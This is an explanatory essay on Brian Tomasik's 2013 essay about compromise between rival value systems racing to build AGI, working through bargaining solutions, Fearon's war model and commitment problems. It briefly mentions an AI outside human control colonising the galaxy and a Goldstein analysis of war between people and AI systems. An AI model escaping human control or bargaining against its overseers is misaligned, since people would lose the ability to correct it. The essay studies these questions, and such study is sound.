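# Brian Tomasik's "Gains from Trade through Compromise" and bargaining over the AI future

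## The 2013 essay and the contest it describes

Brian Tomasik's essay *Gains from Trade through Compromise* (2013) is about rivals with incompatible aims who compete to decide what the long-run future will contain. Tomasik, an American writer on ethics and animal suffering, imagines them racing to build the first artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work. The winner imposes its aims on everything within reach, and the losers get nothing. Tomasik argues that each side can usually expect to get more of what it values by negotiating a settlement than by continuing to race.

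The title comes from economics, where "gains from trade" are the benefits both parties get from an exchange. Here the parties are value systems, which are sets of aims by which a person, group, state or AI ranks outcomes. Two value systems can trade, in Tomasik's sense, when one side can give up something it hardly cares about but the other wants badly.

### Tomasik and the suffering reducers

According to Tomasik's biographical page, Tomasik graduated in computer science from Swarthmore College in 2009 and then worked at Microsoft until 2013, improving Bing's search results. Tomasik had started writing about philosophy earlier. In *History of this website*, on the site Essays on Reducing Suffering, Tomasik recalls having been "a very ordinary utilitarian" before 2006, who judged actions by the balance of happiness over suffering and thought that creating new happy beings was a moral priority.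 During 2006, Tomasik came to think that happiness could not compare with the awfulness of an experience like torture. This change came partly from reading the philosopher David Pearce and partly from a friend who held that no amount of happiness could outweigh extreme suffering. In the essays, Tomasik calls people whose main aim is to reduce suffering "suffering reducers".

In July 2013 Tomasik helped start the Foundational Research Institute, a small think tank to study how to reduce suffering in the far future. He ran a Facebook poll about its name on 11 July and left Microsoft in October, according to the *Timeline of Foundational Research Institute* on the Timelines wiki. According to his résumé, he also wrote essays for the institute, raised its entire 2015 budget and hired its first full-time employee.

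The institute took its present name, the Center on Long-Term Risk, in March 2020. Announcing the change, the Center on Long-Term Risk (2020) called the old name "confusing and grandiose" for a group of its size and said that its work now centred on s-risks, which are risks of suffering on an astronomical scale. The term came into use after the essay. The earliest uses on the Timelines page are a 2016 paper by David Althaus and Lukas Gloor and a 2017 talk by Max Daniel, all writing or speaking for the institute. The Center is now a charity based in London (*Transparency*), and its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025) describes research on reducing conflict and promoting cooperation where powerful AI systems interact.

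Scale is part of the reason people with this one concern should care so much about who holds power over the future. A civilisation that spreads through space could take suffering with it, in transplanted ecosystems or in conscious computer programs. In another essay, *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering*, Tomasik writes that an AI outside human control would colonise the galaxy and would not necessarily share the human concern for the suffering of weaker creatures.

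Suffering reducers also have reason to compromise because they are few. Tomasik called the movement to reduce the suffering of wild animals "small now", though he thought it could grow a good deal. A group with, for illustration, a 2% chance of winning a contest in which the winner controls everything has a 98% chance of ending up with no say. Such a group would do well to trade its chance of total victory for a guarantee on the few points that matter most to it. Other groups may be able to grant that guarantee without giving up much, because few people want suffering for its own sake. When Tomasik renamed the website in 2008, one reason was that almost everyone supports reducing suffering.

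### Where the essay came from

Tomasik dates the first version to 26 July 2013 and the last update to 18 February 2018, so some of the current text may have been written after 2013. The essay is now on the Center's website, but it cannot have first appeared there, because the institute registered its first web domain only on 30 August 2013, five weeks after the essay's first date. It probably first appeared on utilitarian-essays.com, Tomasik's personal site at the time, because links in the PDF version from the main text to the essay's own appendix lead there. It may also have been a blog post before that, since Tomasik announced in December 2013, in *Posts moved to "Essays on Reducing Suffering"* (2013), that he had moved his better blog posts to the personal site during the previous two months.

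Tomasik shared credit for the central idea. In the acknowledgements, he wrote that the essay was inspired by a discussion with Lucius Caviola, who later worked as a psychologist of moral judgement, and that it "draws heavily from the ideas of Carl Shulman", a researcher on the long-run effects of AI. He also said he was influenced by the writings of Jonah Sinick and of Paul Christiano, later a prominent researcher on AI alignment. In the text, he cites Shulman for one specific point, that risk aversion makes parties more willing to cooperate, and the PDF version links to an abstract on this that Shulman wrote for a 2011 conference on AGI.

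### Deep ecologists against animal welfarists

Tomasik opens by imagining two movements that together control the future. The deep ecologists want to keep Earth's ecosystems as they are, including all the suffering in them. Tomasik quotes the philosopher Ned Hettinger, for whom respect for nature "includes painful killings for the purpose of life support". The animal welfarists want to drastically reduce suffering in the wild, even if that means eliminating most wildlife habitats.

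Tomasik kept hearing the ecologists' view in person. In an October 2013 blog post, he describes a stranger in a waiting room who held that suffering isn't really bad and that nature should stay as it is because it is beautifully intricate. Several close friends had given him the same reply.

In the example, two movements are racing to control the first AGI. Whichever wins takes over the light cone, the part of the universe that a civilisation starting from Earth could reach or affect, and enforces its values there. The contest is winner-takes-all, so the loser gets nothing. The two sides have equal resources, so each has a 50% chance of winning.

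Tomasik then assigns each side a value of 100 for total victory and 0 for defeat. The race's expected value to a side is the average of these values, weighted by the probability of each outcome. For the ecologists this is 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0 = 50, and it is the same for the welfarists. The pair (50, 50) is the disagreement point, which is what each side can expect if they make no deal. Neither side has reason to accept a deal that gives it less than 50.

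A deal can give them more because the ecologists do not care equally about every animal. They may care more about the diversity of species than the number of organisms, and more about big, majestic animals than about termites and cockroaches. Some might accept lifelike robots in place of certain animals, with the robots' capacity to suffer switched off when they are eaten. Others might accept virtual-reality simulations of Earth's original wildlife that leave out the computations in which suffering would occur. So the welfarists offer to remove 60% of the suffering wild animals, starting with those the ecologists value least, such as insects that the big animals do not depend on. They would keep some copies of everything for diversity and add some robots and simulations. Tomasik supposes that the ecologists would find this about 60% as good as complete victory.

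| Outcome | Value to the ecologists | Value to the welfarists |
|---|---|---|
| The ecologists win the race | 100 | 0 |
| The welfarists win the race | 0 | 100 |
| The race at even odds, before the result | 50 | 50 |
| The negotiated deal | about 60 | about 60 |

The ecologists lose 60% of the animals but still get 60% of what they wanted, because the animals that remain matter more to them, on average, than those removed. If they valued every animal equally, they would get only 40% and would refuse the deal, since they can expect 50% from the race. An even split of such interchangeable animals would give each side 50%, which is no better than racing, so the whole surplus comes from the choice of which animals go. Each side's gain from compromise, meaning what it gets beyond its disagreement point, is about 10 points on its own scale. Because the two scales are separate, the figures show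 only that each side prefers the deal to the race, not that both benefit equally in any deeper sense.

Tomasik also graphs the example, with one side's value on each axis. A straight line joins the two corners at which one side wins outright. Each point on the line represents a race at particular odds, and the midpoint represents an even race. A curve bowing above the line marks the Pareto frontier, the set of achievable outcomes in which neither side can do better without the other doing worse. Tomasik draws the 60–60 deal just inside this curve, so another deal could be slightly better for both sides. Many deals between the disagreement point and the frontier would be better for both sides than racing, and choosing among them is a further problem in bargaining theory.

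Tomasik writes that the curve bows outwards when the two sets of values "are not complete polar opposites of each other". It bows far in his example because the welfarists count the suffering of insects, which are numerous and which the ecologists hardly mind losing. If the welfarists cared mainly about deer and elephants, they would want to remove the animals that the ecologists most want to keep, and most of the gains from compromise would disappear.

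The robots are a weaker part of the offer, as Tomasik admits in a footnote. They would probably have to suffer to some degree to get by in the world, though without predators they would at least escape the fear and pain of being eaten alive. Some nature lovers would also not want them. The footnote cites the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who wrote that he was glad there are predators in his woods even when he does not see them, and that he would be less satisfied with "robot beasties". An ecologist who shares this view values the wildness itself, so the bargain has to rest on the insects and on how much real wilderness survives.

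A larger assumption is that the first AGI gives its owner control of the whole light cone. In his essay on AI and future suffering, Tomasik instead expects a gradual transition, in which many sectors of society adjust together as AI improves, though he does not rule out a sudden one in which a single project pulls far ahead of everyone else. The race in the opening example is best read as the extreme case, where the stakes are easy to calculate and a losing side has the most to fear.

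### A bargain in a legislature

Tomasik's second example is a dispute over robot welfare, with no race and no AGI. A robotics company trains its robots with a reinforcement-learning algorithm, which learns from rewards and punishments. The algorithm works extremely well but makes the robots consciously suffer, and campaigners for robot welfare demand a law against it. After a long and fierce debate, the legislature compromises by letting the company keep using the algorithm only where it can show an ethics committee a clear need. Substantially fewer robots suffer, and the company keeps the algorithm for the uses that matter most to it. Tomasik compares this with present-day disputes over animal testing and thinks a similar scenario would work for psychological experiments on conscious artificial minds.

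He gives no figures here, but the bargain works like the one over wildlife. The company would gain a great deal from some uses of the algorithm and little from others, while the campaigners care about every robot that suffers. A committee that asks for proof of need sorts the uses by their value to the company, so the restriction falls on those that matter least to it. Each side also avoids the risk of losing the vote outright.

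The robot case is much easier than the race in two respects. A side that loses a vote can campaign again next year, whereas the loser in the opening example never gets another chance. The legislature can also turn its compromise into law and have the courts enforce it. No authority can enforce a deal between two rivals racing for AGI, so it is much less certain that either would keep its word.

### Trading with people whose aims one rejects

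Tomasik's argument for compromise applies even to factions that give no weight to the other side's wishes, whereas people often defend compromise as a form of respect. The welfarists in the example need not value untouched wilderness. They accept the deal because it removes more suffering, on average, than the race would. Tomasik writes that compromise remains important "even when you don't care in the slightest" about what the other factions want, or feel apprehensive about it. He adapts a remark by Noam Chomsky to say that people who will not compromise strategically with those they cannot identify with do not believe in strategic compromise at all.

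The blog post about the man in the waiting room ends by extending the same idea. Tomasik says there are good strategic reasons to compromise with people who care more about nature's beauty than about the suffering in it, and that there would be good reasons to compromise even with a paperclip maximiser, a hypothetical AI that aims only to make as many paperclips as possible. The post also mentions a different reason to compromise, for those who think that satisfying any agent's desires is good in itself. The essay does not rely on this second reason, so readers who reject it can still accept the essay's argument.

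Under this argument, therefore, beings are protected only if they have some power or someone with power on their side. The insects and robots do not take part in the bargaining. They are better off because welfarists who had a chance of winning chose to give up part of that chance to help them.

Tomasik applies the reasoning to his own case. He has "significant reservations about human space colonization", since more inhabited worlds could mean more suffering, and he does not himself value the complexity and diversity that many of its supporters hope for. He is still willing to let them pursue it because they care about it so much, and he hopes that in return they will consider safeguards against future suffering. Both sides could gain from this trade, because safeguards might require little sacrifice from the colonisers and would matter a great deal to suffering reducers.

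The terms are loose, though. Tomasik offers to drop opposition that a small movement could hardly have made effective in 2013, and asks the other side only to "consider" safeguards. If the safeguards never came, he would have accepted what he considers a worse future and received nothing in return.

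## How the essay calculates the gains and divides them

In the opening example, Tomasik supposes that a deal would be worth about 60 to each side. Later in the essay, and in an appendix on dividing "the compromise pie", he explains where such a surplus comes from and how rivals might choose among the many deals that would suit them all.

### Where the surplus comes from

According to Tomasik, the ecologists lose little value by making concessions because control has diminishing returns. A side uses the first units of control for its most important concerns, so each further unit adds less value than the one before.

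Tomasik finds another source of gain by treating the light cone as a market. Stars, planets, databases and source code are the goods, and each value system is a customer that uses them to produce what it values. One example pits paperclip maximisers against eudaimonia maximisers, who want to fill the universe with flourishing minds. Both are risk-neutral, so each values a 30% chance of winning everything as much as owning 30% of everything. The eudaimonia maximisers mainly need stars, for energy, while the paperclip maximisers need planets, for iron and carbon. Both sides therefore gain if the eudaimonia maximisers trade planets for the paperclip maximisers' stars.

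Tomasik gives no numbers for this swap, but suppose, for illustration, that each side values the whole of its preferred resource at 90 and the whole of the other at 10. An even split of both resources is worth 45 + 5 = 50 to each side, the same as the expected value of a race at even odds. If the side that prefers stars takes all of them and the other side takes all the planets, each gets 90. Neither side has diminishing returns in this example, since the last star is worth as much as the first, so the whole gain comes from their different needs.

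A deal can also work as insurance. Tomasik imagines an egoist who wants one immortal copy of herself, perhaps with five or ten backups, and has little use for the rest of the universe. Her chance of winning the race might be one in a billion. A deal could give her the copy while taking very little from everyone else, and her chance of getting it would then equal the chance that the deal goes through. Only one side has to dislike risk for both to benefit. Losing a few million dollars matters little to an insurance company but a lot to its customers, so both gain from the policy. Tomasik adds that egoists could bargain together to avoid the effort of making separate deals, as in a group insurance plan, and that those with more power could get better cover.

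*Comparing Bargaining Solutions in the Shadow of Conflict* (Anbarci, Skaperdas and Syropoulos, 2002) proves a similar result for two parties who dispute a piece of land. In its model, each party can fight for all the land or accept a share equal to its probability of winning. Extra land adds less and less to a party's output, so a guaranteed medium-sized holding produces more than a gamble between a very large holding and a very small one produces on average. Both parties therefore prefer the share.

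### Paying others to avoid suffering

The market analogy also covers side effects. Many factions might want to run learning algorithms that contain "suffering subroutines", parts of a program that suffer. Tomasik compares these to pollution. The economist Ronald Coase argued that polluters and their neighbours can often bargain their way to an efficient outcome, and Tomasik suggests that negative utilitarians, who aim only to minimise suffering, could make a similar bargain. They would give up stars and planets that they had some chance of controlling, and in return the other factions would switch to painless algorithms that need slightly more resources.

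Suppose the negative utilitarians have a 5% chance of winning and that switching to painless algorithms would reduce the other factions' output by 2%. Without a deal, the others can expect 95% of what total victory would bring them. If the negative utilitarians drop out of the race in return for the switch, the others get 98%. The negative utilitarians go from a 5% chance of preventing this suffering to near certainty, provided the others keep their word. On these assumptions, a deal is possible whenever the percentage of output lost to the switch is smaller than the negative utilitarians' percentage chance of winning.

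In an ordinary pollution dispute, the law may make the polluter pay. The racing factions have no such law, so those who object to the suffering must offer the other side something in exchange for reducing it. Tomasik also warns that results from economics may hold only roughly here, because buyers and sellers may be few and badly informed. Markets also depend on contracts and courts, which he thinks are much harder to provide in the "wild west" of AI development.

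### Agents with less reason to deal

The case for insurance depends on how an agent's value grows with its resources. The table compares a 50% chance of the whole light cone with a guaranteed half of it, for agents that value the whole at 100. The square-root row illustrates diminishing returns, and the other two rows follow cases in the essay.

| How value grows with resources | A 50% chance of everything | A guaranteed half |
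|---|---|---|
| With the square root | 50 | about 71 |
| In proportion | 50 | 50 |
| With the square | 50 | 25 |

In a footnote, Tomasik applies the proportional case to a paperclip maximiser and a staple maximiser. Their aims exclude each other because the same metal cannot be in both a staple and a paperclip. If the paperclip maximiser has twice the power, both are indifferent between a guaranteed split of two-thirds to one-third and a fight at the same odds, so neither gains from compromise. More generally, according to a 2025 argument, views linear in resources have little to gain from trade. But such views can still gain if they want different resources, as the eudaimonia maximisers and their rivals do. The footnote also leaves out losses from fighting. If the fight used up some of the metal, even the staple and paperclip maximisers would gain by avoiding it.

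The last row describes an agent that thinks the value of a happy brain grows with the square of its size. If M is all the matter in the light cone, a 50% chance of using it all is worth M²/2 to this agent, while a guaranteed half is worth (M/2)², or only M²/4. Tomasik thinks such agents are rare but that others should be cautious about the possibility.

Even this agent could accept some deals. Suppose it faces the agent in the first row at even odds. That rival would accept anything over a quarter of the resources, because a quarter is worth 50 to it. The quadratic agent would accept anything over about 71%. Giving the rival 27% and the quadratic agent 73% therefore makes both better off than racing, which fits Tomasik's point that one side's dislike of risk is enough for a deal.

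### The Nash bargaining solution

The mathematician John Nash described a bargaining problem in terms of the outcomes the parties could reach together and the outcome if they fail to agree, called the disagreement point. His answer, the Nash bargaining solution, is the deal that maximises the product of the parties' gains over the disagreement point. Philosophers have since used his framework for theories of justice, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory and Ethics*.

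The product is useful here because the ranking of deals does not depend on the units. If the ecologists scored outcomes from 0 to 1,000 instead of 0 to 100, every product would be ten times as large and the same deal would still rank first. The method therefore doesn't require comparing one side's points with the other's.

Tomasik works through a version of the wildlife dispute in which the welfarists have a 20% chance of winning and the ecologists 80%. Let A be the welfarists' value from a deal and D the ecologists'. For illustration, he uses the frontier

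D = 100 − A²/100.

The first concessions on this curve cost the ecologists very little. Raising A from 0 to 10 costs them 1 point, whereas raising it from 90 to 100 costs them 19. The disagreement point is (20, 80), so both sides would accept any deal on the frontier with A between 20 and about 44.7. The Nash solution maximises

(A − 20)(D − 80) = (A − 20)(20 − A²/100).

At the maximum, the derivative of this product is zero:

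20 + 0.4A − 0.03A² = 0.

The positive solution is A = 33.3, which makes D about 88.9. Tomasik reached nearly the same answer with a table that goes up in steps of two, where the product is largest at about (34, 88). Compared with racing, the welfarists gain about 13 points and the ecologists about 9.

With equal odds, the disagreement point moves to (50, 50) and the same method gives about (60.8, 63.1). The opening example's 60–60 deal is slightly worse for both sides, and the ecologists could have had 64 with the welfarists still at 60.

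Tomasik notes that other bargaining solutions rest on different principles that are also intuitive. Anbarci and colleagues compare three of these solutions, and the next table applies them and Nash's to Tomasik's frontier.

| Rule | What it does | Deal at 20–80 odds (A, D) | Deal at 50–50 odds (A, D) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split the surplus | Gives both sides the same gain in points | 30.6, 90.6 | 61.8, 61.8 |
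| Nash | Maximises the product of the gains | 33.3, 88.9 | 60.8, 63.1 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | Gives both sides the same fraction of their largest possible gain | 33.5, 88.8 | 60.8, 63.0 |
| Equal sacrifice | Leaves both sides the same number of points short of their best possible deal | 35.9, 87.1 | 59.9, 64.2 |

The surplus-splitting and equal-sacrifice rules compare points across the two sides, so they make sense only if a point means the same to both. The choice of rule matters much less here than the odds. At 20–80 odds, switching rules changes the welfarists' result by about 5 points at most, while equal odds would add at least 24 points under any of the rules.

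### Leverage beyond raw power

The division can depend on what each side has to offer as well as on its power. Tomasik also represents each value system as a vector, a list of the weights it gives to different goods, and considers adding the vectors in proportion to power. For a paperclip maximiser with twice the power of a staple maximiser, the sum is 2 × (1, 0) + (0, 1) = (2, 1), so two-thirds of the resources go to paperclips. He then supposes that someone designs a staple with room for paperclips inside. The staple maximiser would not normally put any there, but it can now offer to do so in return for more than a third of the resources.

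Suppose resources spent on the new staples also yield half as many paperclips as they would if spent on paperclips alone. The Nash solution then gives the staple maximiser half the resources instead of a third. The paperclip maximiser ends up with 75% of the paperclips it could have made with everything, compared with an expected 67% from fighting. The weaker side gets a larger share of the resources because its spending now also benefits its rival.

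### More than two factions

With several factions, a deal is also unstable if some of them can do better by making a separate one. Suppose there are three equal factions, and any two are certain to win if they act together. If all three agree to take a third each, two can break away and take half each. The faction left out can then offer one of those two a little more than half, and so on without end.

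Game theorists study this problem using the core, which Shapley (1965), in *Notes on N-Person Games VII*, defined as the set of outcomes that no coalition can block. The core is empty in the example of the three factions. It is never empty in a convex game, where the incentive to join a coalition increases as the coalition grows, but Tomasik doubts that real situations will always be convex.

Tomasik also writes that the core of a convex game is unique, which is a mistake if it means that only one division is stable. Oyama (2023), in *Cores of Convex Games*, gives an example with two players who can get 1 each alone and 3 together. The core contains every split of the 3 that gives each player at least 1, including (1, 2), (1.5, 1.5) and (2, 1). A summary of Shapley's later paper, *Cores of convex games* (1971), describes the core as "quite large". The slip may come from another of Shapley's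 results, that a convex game has only one "stable set", which is a different kind of solution. This set coincides with the core and usually contains many divisions.

The Shapley value gives a single division. It applies when utility is transferable, meaning that one party can pass value to another without loss, as with money. Each party receives the average amount it adds to the group across every order in which the parties could join. In Oyama's example, the first player to join adds 1 and the second adds 2, so each receives 1.5. In a convex game, the Shapley value always lies in the core.

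The wildlife dispute does not meet this condition, because its frontier is curved and when one side gives up a point, the other does not always gain exactly one. For disputes like this among several factions, Tomasik cites Sergiu Hart's *A comparison of non-transferable utility values* (2004), which compares a proposal by John Harsanyi, one by Shapley, and one by Michael Maschler and Guillermo Owen. These proposals can produce different divisions, and Tomasik can only hope that one will come to seem the natural choice.

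Hart and Mas-Colell (1996) described a bargaining procedure that leads to Maschler and Owen's proposal in general, to the Shapley value when utility is transferable, and to Nash's solution when only a deal among everyone can create gains. This favours Maschler and Owen's proposal, but only for factions that accept the procedure. Ray and Vohra (2024) instead keep Nash's product and treat a coalition's threat to leave as a limit on which deals are possible. Factions could agree on every fact and still disagree about which of these methods to use.

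### Shares that follow power

Tomasik thinks the shares in a compromise should roughly follow each side's probability of winning. That probability depends on the side's money, political and cultural influence, technology and potential for growth. He concedes that the result is "might makes right" and conflicts with the intuition that everyone deserves an equal say, but he sees no way to avoid this. Even if a faction gives equal weight to every organism, its influence on the deal will still depend on its power.

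The calculations above support a weaker rule, in which a side's chance of winning sets the least it will accept, and what it gets beyond that depends on the shape of the frontier. With a 20% chance, the welfarists get 33.3 under Nash's solution. In the illustration with stars and planets, a side with the same chance gets 90, because its rival places little value on what that side takes.

The philosopher John Rawls objected to Nash bargaining as a model of the social contract partly because it rewards whoever has the stronger threat. *Justice as Optimific Bargaining* answers this objection by giving the parties disagreement points that serve as rights and equalise their bargaining power. Rivals racing for AGI have no authority above them to uphold such rights. Rawls's objection does not refute Tomasik's claim, which concerns what rivals would accept rather than what they deserve, but a deal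 that both prefer to racing can still be unjust.

Because power changes over time, a weak faction also has to decide when to settle. Tomasik expects the movement to reduce wild-animal suffering to grow, so he would not make an early compromise "for too little in concessions". He compares this with startup founders deciding whether to sell. Groupon turned down a $5.75 billion offer from Google in 2010, and by 2012 its market value had fallen below that, so the example also shows the risk of holding out. If both sides expect the movement to grow, their estimates of its chance of winning already include that growth, and it can ask for a better deal now. Waiting makes sense only if the movement has better reason for optimism than its rivals recognise, and even then a risk-averse group should hesitate.

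If rivals can change their odds before they negotiate, they could also waste much of the surplus on doing so. Tomasik's calculations take the odds as given, so this extends his argument. Under Nash's solution, raising the welfarists' chance from 20% to 50% raises their result from 33.3 to 60.8, or about 0.9 points for each percentage point. In a race with no deal, each percentage point adds exactly 1 point. The prospect of a deal therefore leaves rivals with most of their incentive to build up power.

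Anbarci and colleagues analyse this kind of waste. In their model, each side decides how much to spend on "guns", which can also stand for lawyers or lobbyists, and the two then divide the land by a rule known in advance. Identical rivals each get half the land under every rule, so their guns gain them nothing. They spend most when the rule is to split the surplus and least under equal sacrifice, which depends least on the disagreement point. The order is the same on Tomasik's frontier, where, over the same range of odds, a percentage point of odds is worth about 1.04 points to the welfarists if the sides split the surplus and 0.80 under equal sacrifice.

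*Rules for Dividing a Disputed Resource* (Garfinkel and Syropoulos 2017) extends the model to rivals who can trade after they settle. Equal rivals who expect war each spend half their resources on arms. If they divide the resource by Nash's solution, they spend less, but always something. Under the equal-sacrifice rule, both sides can go unarmed when the gains from trade are large. The stars and planets example suggests why large gains help. The full swap is the Nash solution at any odds from 18–82 to 82–18, so extra power within that range gains a side nothing, although this would not hold as exactly with a smoother frontier.

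Rivals might therefore benefit from agreeing early on a rule that gives little weight to threats, though the stronger side has less reason to want one. At 20–80 odds, equal sacrifice gives the ecologists 87.1 and splitting the surplus gives them 90.6, so they would need to save at least 3.5 points on the race to prefer equal sacrifice. Anbarci and colleagues proved the advantage of equal sacrifice only for identical rivals, and their simulations showed that when rivals are very unequal, there may be no rule that is best for both. Suffering reducers with a small chance of winning would be in such an unequal contest.

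## Why rivals may not reach or keep a deal, and Tomasik's remedies of 2013 and 2014

Tomasik asks why animals and people fight as much as they do if compromise is so beneficial. He gives the example of two bull seals fighting over a harem of 100 cows. If the seals look evenly matched, they could take 50 cows each and avoid the injuries. States could likewise divide whatever they might go to war over. In 2008, the philosopher Toby Ord suggested that charities for and against gun control should give some of the money they spend cancelling each other out to a cause both support. Tomasik had never heard of an organisation that arranged this.

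Tomasik can only guess at why rivals fail to compromise. A seal may find it harder to estimate its odds of winning than to fight and find out. Opposing charities may each overrate their own effectiveness, or the less effective one may refuse to admit that it achieves less per dollar. In a footnote, he shows that sharing could last among animals once it was common, if the sharers shared only with each other and fought everyone else. Hawks, which always fight, and doves, which always give way, would both do worse than the sharers. But the sharers would have to recognise one another, and a hawk that could pass for a sharer would take everything. Rivals negotiating over AGI likewise worry that the other side is only pretending to cooperate.

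### Fearon's bargaining model of war

Tomasik cites the political scientist James Fearon on wars between states. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) asks why states that know war is costly do not settle beforehand. Suppose states A and B dispute something worth 1 in total. A would win a war with probability p, and the war would cost A c_A and B c_B. If both states are indifferent to risk, fighting is worth p − c_A to A and 1 − p − c_B to B. Any deal that gives A a share between p − c_A and p + c_B is therefore better for both than fighting.

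In Fearon's example, two sides have $100 to divide. Each can pay $20 to fight for an even chance of winning it all, so war is worth 0.5 × 100 − 20 = $30 to each. In whole dollars, any split that gives each side at least $31 is better than war for both.

In Fearon's model, the surplus comes from avoiding the losses of war, whereas Tomasik's wildlife race involves no such losses and the gain comes from diminishing returns. The two gains can add together. Fearon notes that risk aversion widens the range of acceptable deals and would leave some room for agreement even if war caused no losses. His result does not cover agents who prefer a gamble to a sure share, like the one in Tomasik's essay that values brains by the square of their size.

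Since acceptable deals nearly always exist, Fearon asks what stops states from reaching or keeping them. He considers private information that states have reason to misrepresent, commitment problems, and indivisible stakes.

### Secrets and bluffs

If both sides in the $100 example are certain of winning, each values war at $80, and no split gives both that much. With milder overconfidence and the same costs, some split is still acceptable to both until each puts its own chance of winning at about 70%.

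Honest talk would clear up such disagreements, but a state that gains by looking strong has reason to exaggerate, so its rival discounts its claims. Before the war of 1904, Russia underrated Japan's army. Japan could not have persuaded Russia just by claiming that its forces were good, and explaining how it planned to win would have made winning less likely. An AGI project could face the same difficulty if the evidence that it was ahead would also help a rival catch up.

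Tomasik hopes that very rational agents will one day have little trouble agreeing on facts. He relies partly on Robert Aumann's theorem that rational agents who start from the same assumptions and know each other's opinions cannot go on disagreeing. Fearon cites the same theorem but concludes that disagreements between rational states must come from information that one side has and the other lacks. Rationality alone would not make a rival disclose that information. Fearon also knew of no clear historical case of a leader becoming less confident of victory because an opponent refused to back down, which should sometimes have happened if leaders learned from each other's confidence.

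Even people who only want the truth can have a reason not to give way. In Tomasik's example, Alice thinks there are 180 countries and Bob thinks there are 210. If both give way, they meet at 195, which was the US State Department's count. If only Bob moves to 195 and they then average their views, they get 187.5, which is less accurate than if neither had moved. Tomasik admits that he sometimes overstates his views for this reason.

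Bargaining with AI systems could make the problem worse. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein applies Fearon's model to conflict between people and AI systems. He expects disagreement about relative strength to be especially likely, because AI capabilities are hard to measure and AI systems may analyse the same information differently from people.

### Promises that a winner can break

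According to Tomasik, Fearon showed that two states with perfect information "should always prefer a negotiation over fighting". They should prefer a deal that holds, but they may not get one. Even when both sides know everything about each other, they can face a commitment problem, in which a deal fails because one side will later have reason to break it and cannot bind itself now. Tomasik is more careful in his companion essay *Possible Ways to Promote Compromise* (2013), where he writes that compromise is "usually" the best outcome under perfect information.

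Fearon illustrates the problem with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, though both prefer living in peace to a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other to keep the peace. The same problem arises in the $100 example if attacking first raises a side's chance of winning from 50% to 75%. A first strike is then worth $55 to either side, and no split of $100 can give both sides that much.

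Shifts in power cause a related problem. Suppose A's chance of winning a war will rise from p₁ now to p₂ in the next period and then stay there. A would like to promise B that it will not use its new strength to demand more, but B knows that A will. In Fearon's model, B attacks now if

δp₂ − p₁ > c_B(1 − δ)²,

where δ, between 0 and 1, is the weight each side gives to the next period relative to the present one. For patient states, δ is close to 1 and the right-hand side almost vanishes, because the one-off cost of a war counts for little against an endless future. Even a small expected rise in A's power can then lead to war. B may not expect A ever to attack. It fights to avoid the terms it would have to accept in a later peace.

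Fearon finds indivisible stakes the least convincing explanation, since states can usually add side payments or draw lots. Mafia families have apparently avoided wars by using lotteries to allocate construction contracts. Powell (2006) treats indivisibility as a kind of commitment problem. Drawing lots for a throne would be less destructive than fighting over it, but the loser would have to accept the result. Rivals could easily divide the stars and planets of the light cone, so indivisibility matters less here than whether they would respect the division.

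In an AGI race, the shift in power could be total. Suppose the ecologists and welfarists agree on the 60–60 deal and the welfarists stop racing. Once the ecologists have AGI, they can keep the deal, which gives each side 60, or break it, which gives them 100 and the welfarists 0. Since racing was worth 50 to the welfarists, they should stop only if they think the ecologists have more than a five in six chance of keeping the deal.

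A weaker group needs less trust to accept a deal. Under the Nash solution worked out earlier, welfarists with a 20% chance of winning would get 33.3, so they should accept if the promise is more than 60% likely to be kept. The negative utilitarians with a 5% chance, who were offered near certainty, should accept if that likelihood is only slightly above 5%. Suffering reducers could therefore reasonably accept a rather doubtful promise, though they would still need some reason to think the winner might keep it.

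Tomasik concedes that he has no mechanism for holding rivals to a deal, which he thinks is especially hard if one faction controls the light cone "and has no more opposition". He calls this an urgent area for research.

The same difficulty appears in recent work on states. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask whether the United States could credibly promise not to use a decisive lead in AI to threaten other countries' survival. A public promise reassures rivals only if the country would lose more by breaking it than it could gain from the lead, and the damage to its reputation might look trivial beside that gain. Leaders and their aims also change. Patell and Guest think restraint is more feasible if rivals doubt that a decisive lead is possible, because a modest reassurance might then be enough to prevent an attack. More pessimistically, *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues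 that no realistic commitment between states would change their incentives when survival is at stake.

However, the winner of a race between states might not be able to take everything. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, Fearon argues that AGI will not give a state a reliable disarming strike against a well-prepared nuclear power, or a perfect defence against one. A nuclear-armed loser could still punish the winner for breaking a deal. Karl Mueller adds in the same volume that fear of a disarming strike could itself provoke an attack. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) gives reasons to doubt that states would act on this fear, since policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and both leading countries have nuclear weapons. None of this protects a small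 movement, which has no weapons to punish a broken promise.

### Repeated dealings

Tomasik's main reply to the problem of trust is that rivals usually meet more than once. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do worse if they both defect than if they both cooperate. He accepts that a race for the first AGI is a one-shot dilemma, but the race includes many earlier steps at which rivals can reward cooperation or punish defection. He cites the political scientist Robert Axelrod's tournaments, in which successful strategies started by cooperating and answered defection with defection.

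He gives a gentler example in *Reasons to Be Nice to Other Value Systems* (2014). Supporters of two text editors, Emacs and Vi, will both have booths at a university fair. An hour of general organising brings each side 10 email signups, while an hour on a side's own booth brings that side 15 and the other none. Because each side considers the rival editor harmful, it subtracts half a point for each rival signup. The table gives the resulting values, with Emacs first.

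| | Vi helps organise | Vi improves its own booth |
|---|---|---|
| **Emacs helps organise** | 10, 10 | −2.5, 20 |
| **Emacs improves its own booth** | 20, −2.5 | 7.5, 7.5 |

Each side does 10 points better by working on its own booth, whatever the other side does, yet both would be better off if both helped each other. The gain from cooperation depends on how much each side dislikes the other's signups. If each subtracted a full point for every rival signup, both would score 0 whether both helped or neither did.

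Now suppose the fair is held every year and each side helps until the other fails to, then never helps again. A side that defects gains 10 points once and loses 2.5 in every later year. Cooperating is then in a side's interest only if the chance of another fair is always at least 80%.

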